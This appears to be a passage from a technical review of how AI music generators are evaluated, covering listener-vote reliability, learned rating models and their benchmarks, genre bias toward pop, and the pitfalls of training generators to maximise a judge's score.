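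Averaging removes most of this noise from the scores of whole systems. Each system in MusicPrefs took part in 720 comparisons. If the votes are independent, the logarithm of its strength has a standard error of roughly 0.07, compared with a standard deviation of 0.31 between systems. That gives a reliability of about 1 − 0.07²/0.31² = 0.95, so a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.97. Random voting can therefore explain poor agreement on single clips, but not a correlation near zero between system rankings. This calculation doesn't account for the choice of annotators. Nine people cast all the votes, and a different nine might have had other tastes. The disagreement over Riffusion suggests that the choice of annotators matters more than the number of votes.

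### How old the tested systems are

The systems in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Grötschla and colleagues used Suno and Udio in mid-2024, when Suno was at version 3.5. The newest system in MusicPrefs, Stable Audio Open, is also from 2024. *TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 systems, including Lyria 3, Stable Audio 3 and ACE-Step. Only four of the 13 appear in MusicPrefs or AIME, and all four are older open models. Adorni and colleagues left out FAD because it can't compare a single clip with its specification, and they have not yet checked their own scores against listeners.

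Newer systems are probably harder for a distance to rank correctly. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for songs with vocals, the first model would beat the last about 74% of the time, so the range of quality is much closer to that of MusicPrefs than to that of AIME, where the figure is 93%. If today's best systems are also further above the reference tracks than Suno v3.5 was, closeness to those tracks will be an even poorer sign of quality. Researchers can still test a new distance on the published clips from 2024, but they need new votes to check whether it ranks current systems correctly.

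## Models trained to predict listeners' ratings

Developers can also train a model to predict how listeners would judge a clip. The model scores each clip separately and needs no reference set, but training it takes thousands of human ratings or votes. Its scores depend on which listeners took part and what music they heard.

### How a judge learns

Most judges use a pretrained encoder to turn the clip into an embedding and a much smaller network to turn the embedding into a score. Developers usually train only the small network. In TuneJury, Kim and colleagues combine CLAP and MERT embeddings of the sound with a CLAP embedding of the prompt, for a total of 2,048 numbers. The small network has 2.8 million parameters and can be trained in minutes on one graphics card.

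If the training data are ratings, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted rating − listeners' average rating)²

If the data are votes between two clips, A and B, the judge scores each clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that A beats B. The loss is −ln of the probability that the judge gave to the clip the listener chose. For example, scores of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B give A a 73% chance of winning, so the loss is 0.31 if the listener chose A and 1.31 if the listener chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the votes.

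A model trained on ratings gives scores on the listeners' scale, but it also learns from differences in how strictly people rate. A model trained on votes, such as TuneJury, has no fixed scale, so a score of 0.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another clip's score.

### Where the ratings come from

MusicEval contains 2,748 clips from 31 systems. The clips average about 22 seconds, and each has five expert ratings. SongEval has 2,399 complete songs in Chinese and English, about 140 hours of music. Musicians rated each song from 1 to 5 for coherence, memorability, natural vocal phrasing, clear structure and overall musicality. Every pair of these five scores correlates above 0.95, so together they provide little more information than a single score would.

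SongEval also released a model trained on its ratings, and the developers of several song generators have used it to evaluate their systems. Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics has a wider scope. It was trained on 500 hours of rated audio, including music, and gives four scores out of 10: production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness.

Kim and colleagues trained TuneJury on about 17,500 pairs. Most come from votes in AIME, with smaller numbers from MusicPrefs and Music Arena. They made the rest from SongEval by pairing songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point.

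Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MuseCritic*, trained a judge that writes a review before it gives a score:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received 2,199 SongEval songs with their ratings, and wrote a critique of each that fitted the ratings without stating them. Music experts checked every critique.
2. A smaller audio language model learned to write such critiques from the song alone.
3. This model wrote its own critique of each song, then learned to predict the five ratings from the song and the critique together.

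On 200 songs kept out of training, MuseCritic's predictions had an average squared error of 0.23 and a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the musicians' ratings. A model with SongEval's design, trained on the same songs as MuseCritic, had an error of 0.29 and a correlation of 0.85. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training, had a correlation of only 0.57.

The critique seems to help less than these figures suggest. A version of MuseCritic without the critique had an error of 0.50 but ranked the songs just as well. Its scores were bunched near the top of the scale. Since its Pearson correlation was also almost the same (0.905 against 0.907), rescaling its scores linearly should remove nearly all of the extra error.

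### Scores on a common benchmark

*CMI-RewardBench* tests judges on four sets of human judgements. Two sets contain ratings, of 500 clips from the PAM collection and 413 from MusicEval. The other two contain choices between two clips, with 1,340 votes from Music Arena and 500 from CMI-Pref, a new collection whose prompts can include lyrics or a reference recording. The benchmark's own judge, CMI-RM, was trained first on 110,000 pairs labelled by a language model, and then on human judgements.

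The newest model in the table is CloudEar, which He and Huang (2026) trained partly on about 7,000 hours of privately rated music. They kept only songs rated by more than 200 listeners. CloudEar also measures technical faults such as clipping. Its scores in the table come from He and Huang, and the other models' scores come from Kim and colleagues.

| Judge | PAM (Spearman) | MusicEval (Spearman) | CMI-Pref (correct choices) | Music Arena (correct choices) |
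|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobox Aesthetics | 0.54 | 0.62 | 71.6% | 67.4% |
| SongEval's judge | 0.70 | 0.69 | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| TuneJury | 0.61 | 0.67 | 71.4% | 71.9%* |
| CMI-RM | 0.66 | 0.83* | 78.2%* | 73.4% |
| CloudEar | 0.73 | – | 81.8%* | 76.6%* |

An asterisk means the judge was trained on other clips or votes from the same collection, which makes the test easier. CMI-RM's correlation is 0.83 on MusicEval, where it had this advantage, and 0.66 on PAM, where it did not.

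Small differences between judges' scores mean little. Zhuang and colleagues tested seven judges on 733 Music Arena pairs. MuseCritic came first with 71.35%, but it got only four more pairs right than SongEval's judge, which came fourth. When He and Huang ran CMI-RM themselves, it got 71.9% on Music Arena instead of 73.4%.

These results are still much better than those of older metrics that can score single clips. On MusicEval, the Pearson correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.62 for Audiobox's enjoyment score and −0.02 for MusicGen's average loss. Models trained on ratings also handle noise better. White noise can lower MusicGen's loss, but TuneJury gives it a score of about −4, compared with an average of −0.18 for 20 human recordings.

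TuneJury's choices are also more reliable when the two scores are further apart. On held-out pairs from its four training collections, it was right 71% of the time. It did no better than guessing (46%) when the scores were less than 0.13 apart, but was right 97% of the time when they were at least 2.64 apart. Many of the pairs with large gaps came from SongEval, from which Kim and colleagues had removed pairs with close ratings.

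### How good could a judge be?

When three annotators judged the CMI-Pref test pairs again, they agreed with the original answers on musicality 75.2% of the time. CloudEar matches 81.8% of those answers. It can do better than a second person because it doesn't have to reproduce one person's taste. Suppose each annotator picks the more popular clip 85.5% of the time. Two annotators then agree with probability

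0.855² + 0.145² = 0.752

but a judge that always picks the more popular clip matches 85.5% of the answers. If instead half of the pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are toss-ups, annotators still agree 75% of the time, and even a perfect judge can't do better than 75%. The real limit probably lies between these figures, so CloudEar may already be close to it.

The limit for Music Arena is less certain. The two TuneJury developers judged 30 of the pairs. They matched 63% and 70% of the recorded votes, but agreed with each other on 87%. Perhaps they listened more carefully than the site's visitors, or had similar tastes. With only 30 pairs, either developer's true rate of agreement with visitors could be below 55% or close to 80%.

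Judges are much weaker at predicting ratings of prompt adherence. TuneJury's score has a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with PAM's ratings of musicality but only 0.25 with its ratings of how well the music fits the text. Part of the reason may be that listeners give better-sounding music credit for following the prompt. He and Huang found that HEAR, a judge that doesn't take the prompt as input, picked the clip that annotators thought followed the prompt better 70% of the time, compared with 64% for a score based on the similarity between the prompt and the audio. Another possible explanation for this result is that the systems that sound best also follow prompts best.

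### One judge on five collections

Audiobox's correlation with listeners varies enormously between collections. Li and colleagues ran it on all five of theirs without any further training, apart from a rescaling that cannot change the ranking much. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Audiobox score | MusicEval | SongEval | AIME | Music Arena | MusicPrefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content enjoyment | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
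| Content usefulness | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Production quality | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Production complexity | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Much of the drop in the last two columns probably comes from the numbers Audiobox had to predict. In Music Arena and MusicPrefs, each clip's target is mostly its system's overall rating, so a system's best and worst clips have nearly the same target. If quality varies three times as much within systems as between them, a perfect judge of single clips would correlate with the systems' ratings at only

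1/√(1² + 3²) = 0.32

Counting correct choices avoids this problem and reverses the order of Music Arena and AIME. Audiobox picks the winner in 67% of Music Arena votes, while its enjoyment score picks the winner in 61% of AIME votes. Its lower correlation on Music Arena (0.24, against 0.41 on AIME) therefore doesn't mean that it predicts those listeners' preferences less well.

This can't fully explain the correlation of 0.04 on MusicPrefs. The seven systems in MusicPrefs are close in quality, and its annotators judged conventional musicality, not enjoyment. Audiobox may also overrate one or two of the systems, which would strongly affect a correlation across only seven. The votes are not purely random, since a version of TuneJury trained without MusicPrefs still predicted 69% of them.

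The differences between MusicEval and AIME come from how their ratings were collected and which systems they cover. Five experts rated each MusicEval clip, whereas an AIME clip's target comes from twelve votes by crowd workers, and each vote also depends on the clip it was compared with. MusicEval also covers 31 systems to AIME's 12, and probably a wider range of quality.

### Systems the judge has never heard

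Models that predict listeners' ratings have been least accurate on new systems, which is where developers need them most. The Music Arena votes used for TuneJury end in January 2026. On 799 votes from February and March, its accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, barely better than guessing, and CMI-RM's was 56%. Four of the eleven systems in those votes were new to TuneJury. It was especially biased toward a new version of ACE-Step. When visitors preferred another system's track to ACE-Step's, TuneJury picked ACE-Step's 74% of the time.

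Kim and colleagues tried to correct this by fitting a constant for each system to some of the new votes and subtracting it from that system's scores. About 100 votes were enough to raise accuracy by around five percentage points. But the corrections did not carry over to April, when TuneJury got 64% right without them and slightly less with corrections based on a small number of earlier votes. April's votes also seem to have been harder to predict, since visitors called 35% of the comparisons a tie or said that both tracks were bad.

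Human music can also be unfamiliar to a rating model. PAM's listeners rated its human recordings above the output of all four generators, but TuneJury ranked the same recordings below the output of two versions of MusicGen. Nearly all of TuneJury's training pairs compare one AI clip with another, so it had few examples from which to learn how human recordings should score.

### A preference for pop

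Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* that SongEval's rating model favours pop. Pop makes up 47% of the songs it was trained on, with an average rating of 3.50, while only 67 of the songs are jazz, with an average of 2.44. The musicians who rated the songs may have been right to score the jazz lower, because generators trained mostly on pop could easily make worse jazz. But a model trained on these ratings can learn to mark songs down simply for being jazz.

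To test this, Zhang and colleagues used human recordings, taking 50 tracks from each of ten genres in MTG-Jamendo and 100 from each of ten genres in another collection, M6. On MTG-Jamendo, the judge's scores averaged about 3.5 for pop and less than 2.5 for jazz, almost exactly the averages in the training data. They also trained a separate classifier to measure how much a track resembled pop. Its output had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the judge's scores on MTG-Jamendo and 0.88 on M6.

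Equal numbers and human recordings rule out some explanations, but no listeners rated these tracks, so the pop could simply be better. The comparison with human choices in CMI-Pref is therefore important. The last column of this table shows the judge after Zhang and colleagues retrained it:

| Pair of genres | People chose pop | Original judge chose pop | Retrained judge chose pop |
|---|---|---|---|
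| Pop and classical | 67.5% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Pop and rock | 64.5% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Pop and jazz | 46.2% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Pop and hip-hop | 83.2% | 82.4% | 79.8% |

People often preferred the pop track too, but the original judge exaggerated this preference against every genre except hip-hop. The bias looks much larger in a second set of comparisons, where the judge chose pop over jazz 79.5% of the time, compared with 24.9% in the reference labels. However, those labels came from the language model Qwen3-Omni, which predicted only 54% of Music Arena votes in tests by Zhuang and colleagues, so the second set is weak evidence about human taste.

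The remedy changes the training loss in two ways. First, it cubes each song's squared error. A song with a squared error of 1 counts 1,000 times as much as one with a squared error of 0.1, instead of ten times, so the judge can't reach a low loss by fitting only the easy songs. Second, it adds a penalty when the judge predicts some genres' ratings more accurately than others. Full-length songs take so much memory that the judge trains on only one at a time, so a running average tracks the accuracy for each genre.

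Retraining raised accuracy on CMI-Pref from 68.7% to 71.5%, and the correlation between scores and resemblance to pop fell to 0.62 on MTG-Jamendo and 0.68 on M6. The preference for pop over jazz now matched people's choices, but the preference for pop over classical and rock grew. This may be because the penalty evens out errors across genres, not scores. If the training ratings for a genre are low, an accurate judge will still learn to give it low scores.

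### Training a generator to please a judge

Developers can also use models that predict ratings to improve a generator's output. They can generate several clips for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or train the generator to make clips that score higher. Both uses make the score a less reliable measure of quality, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

Suppose a judge's score is a clip's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of ten clips will score 2.18 points above the mean. Only half of this, 1.09 points, comes from better quality, and the rest is error in the clip's favour.

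Training a generator to raise the predicted rating can distort the score even more, because the generator may produce sounds unlike any the rating model was trained on. TuneJury gives a plain 1,760 Hz tone a score of −0.07, slightly above the average for human recordings. *MR-FlowDPO* found that one of its rewards, meant to measure musical consistency, gave high scores to silence and noise, so it excluded clips whose score was too high.

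The judge that guided the training therefore can't provide independent evidence that the training worked. Modrzejewski and colleagues include a listening test in their protocol, and they also recommend evaluating the system with a judge that wasn't used to train it. A second judge is only partly independent, though, because SongEval's judge, CMI-RM and CloudEar all use encoders from the MuQ family and may share the same errors.

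Kim and colleagues showed that a generator's TuneJury score can improve while its distance from human music (MAD) worsens. They generated 900 clips with a small model, FluxAudio-S, then trained it on the 90 that TuneJury scored highest. With the strongest setting, its average TuneJury score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but its MAD worsened from 1.76 to 2.43. With the gentlest setting, the score rose to −0.10 after one round but fell to −0.43, below its starting value, after two more.

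They argue that the conflict between score and distance is evidence that TuneJury captures a real preference. This isn't convincing, because training a generator for loudness alone would also raise its score and could move it away from human music. They did not ask listeners to compare clips from before and after training, and MAD doesn't track quality reliably enough to replace such a test.

### Checking the gains with listeners

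MusicRL (2024) was an early large-scale attempt to train a music generator on human preferences. According to *MR-FlowDPO*, MusicRL fine-tuned a token-based generator using people's choices between clips, which improved the output but required a lot of human annotation.

*MR-FlowDPO* replaced the annotators with three automatic scores: a CLAP score, Audiobox's production quality, and the consistency reward. The generator made 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. A program then selected 90,000 pairs in which one clip beat the other on all three scores, with a particularly large lead on at least one. Direct preference optimization used these pairs to make the generator favour the winning clips over the losing ones more strongly than the original generator did. These are the results for MelodyFlow, one of the two generators trained this way:

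| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobox production quality | 7.13 | 8.26 |
| Audiobox content enjoyment | 6.69 | 7.72 |
| Variation in tempo (lower is steadier) | 8.01 | 6.11 |
| CLAP score | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| FAD | 4.96 | 11.26 |

The training aimed to raise production quality, so the rise is not independent evidence of improvement. But listeners also consistently preferred the new system to strong rivals for audio quality, musicality and fit to the prompt, so the improvement was real. FAD more than doubled, wrongly indicating a decline. The evaluation used MusicCaps, which contains many poor recordings, so a cleaner sound may have increased FAD. The CLAP score also got worse, even though it was one of the training targets and listeners thought the music fitted the prompts better.

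The listening test doesn't show that the music improved in every way, because listeners who compare two clips at a time can't tell whether a system's output has become less varied. Training towards a few scores could plausibly reduce variety, which could also raise FAD.

Zhuang and colleagues used MuseCritic to train the song generator Muse. For each prompt, Muse generated eight songs and was trained to favour those with above-average MuseCritic scores. Afterwards, all five of its scores from SongEval's scoring model rose by 0.05 to 0.06 points. This is limited evidence that the songs improved, because MuseCritic was itself trained on SongEval's ratings. The two models are therefore likely to share biases, including any preference for pop.

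The Audiobox scores are more independent, though they are still automatic. Production quality barely changed (8.11 to 8.12), and enjoyment rose from 7.33 to 7.45. The largest gain was in production complexity, from 6.37 to 6.52, but that score had almost no correlation with listeners' ratings on MusicEval or AIME. Zhuang and colleagues had experts check MuseCritic's written critiques but did not report a listening test of the songs, so it isn't clear whether listeners would notice these gains.

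In at least one case, training for a higher reward made the music worse. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a 2025 study of systems that improvise with a live musician. Training on a reward made the output coherent but repetitive, because safe choices scored well. The researchers reduced the problem with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the system's output from real music and the system learns to make the two harder to tell apart.
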